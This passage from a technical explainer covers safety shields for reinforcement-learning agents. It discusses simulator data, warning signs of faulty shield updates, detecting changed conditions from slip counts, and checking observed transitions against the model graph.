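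In the aircraft task, the shield initially treats the other aircraft as an opponent. If observations show that the other aircraft is following the standard collision-avoidance rules, the shield drops this assumption and permits a gentler manoeuvre.

These results require expert work. Of the 32 statements the researchers had to prove, software could prove 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Writing the model is probably harder, because the designer has to know the physical law and which quantities stay constant, and nobody has such a law for pedestrians in a busy street.

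### Gathering the data in a simulator

A simulator that can start from any state also avoids the trap, because the designer can sample blocked actions as often as necessary. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their data this way. Brorholt and colleagues do not assume such a simulator, so they have to weigh exploration against the risk of accidents.

The designer should keep simulated and real counts separate. If a simulator has the wrong slip probability, a million simulated steps would outweigh several thousand real ones, and further updates would hardly correct the error. A simulator is more reliable for testing the update loop. The designer can start the shield with wrong probabilities on purpose and measure how long it takes to recover and how many accidents happen meanwhile.

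### Signs that an update has gone wrong

Constant use of the fallback rule is a warning that the shield isn't enforcing its risk limit, although heavy use is normal before the first update. In all of Brorholt and colleagues' environments except the aircraft task, most shields rarely needed the rule after one or two updates. Robust shields based on Hoeffding's inequality sometimes continued to use it. In the aircraft task, the standard shield kept using the rule and exceeded its risk limit. An operator who sees continued heavy use should find out whether the agent has too few data or no safe action exists, since more data will help only if the agent has too few.

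The exploration trap shows up differently. If the shield keeps blocking an action across updates and the action's count doesn't change, the shield is blocking it for lack of data and will continue to do so until someone tests the action or makes a new assumption.

A fall in reward just after an update is less worrying. Brorholt and colleagues saw such falls in three environments, and rewards recovered as the agent adapted to the new shield. A fall that persists may mean the new shield blocks a good route.

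Changed conditions are harder to notice because old records can hide them. Suppose the robot has walked 3,000 steps on the ledge in summer without slipping, then slips three times in its first 300 winter steps. In the combined record, the slip rate is only 0.09%, and the upper limit on the risk of a crossing is about 2.3%, so the shield leaves the ledge open. The winter slip rate alone is 1%, which gives a 9.6% risk per crossing. If that rate continued, the robot would fall about 15 times before the shield closed the ledge based on the combined record.

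In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues warn that after a significant change in the environment, shields cannot guarantee safety until their model reflects the change. The operator should therefore compare recent counts with the intervals from older data. If the summer limit of 0.1% still held on the ledge, the probability of three or more slips in 300 steps would be only about 0.4%, so seeing that many is strong enough evidence to close the ledge and start a new record for winter. This check is especially important for shields whose bounds can only tighten, such as the train's, because they cannot adjust to brakes that wear out.

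A single reliable observation of a transition that the model classed as impossible, such as a robot falling off the road, proves that the graph is wrong. The probability estimates may not reveal the error, however. Brorholt and colleagues' point estimate, for example, counts only the outcomes listed in the graph, so the fall would not change the probabilities. The program therefore needs a separate check that compares every observed transition with the graph. If the check finds a missing transition, the operator should stop the agent, add the transition, look for similar omissions elsewhere and recompute the shield before the agent moves again.
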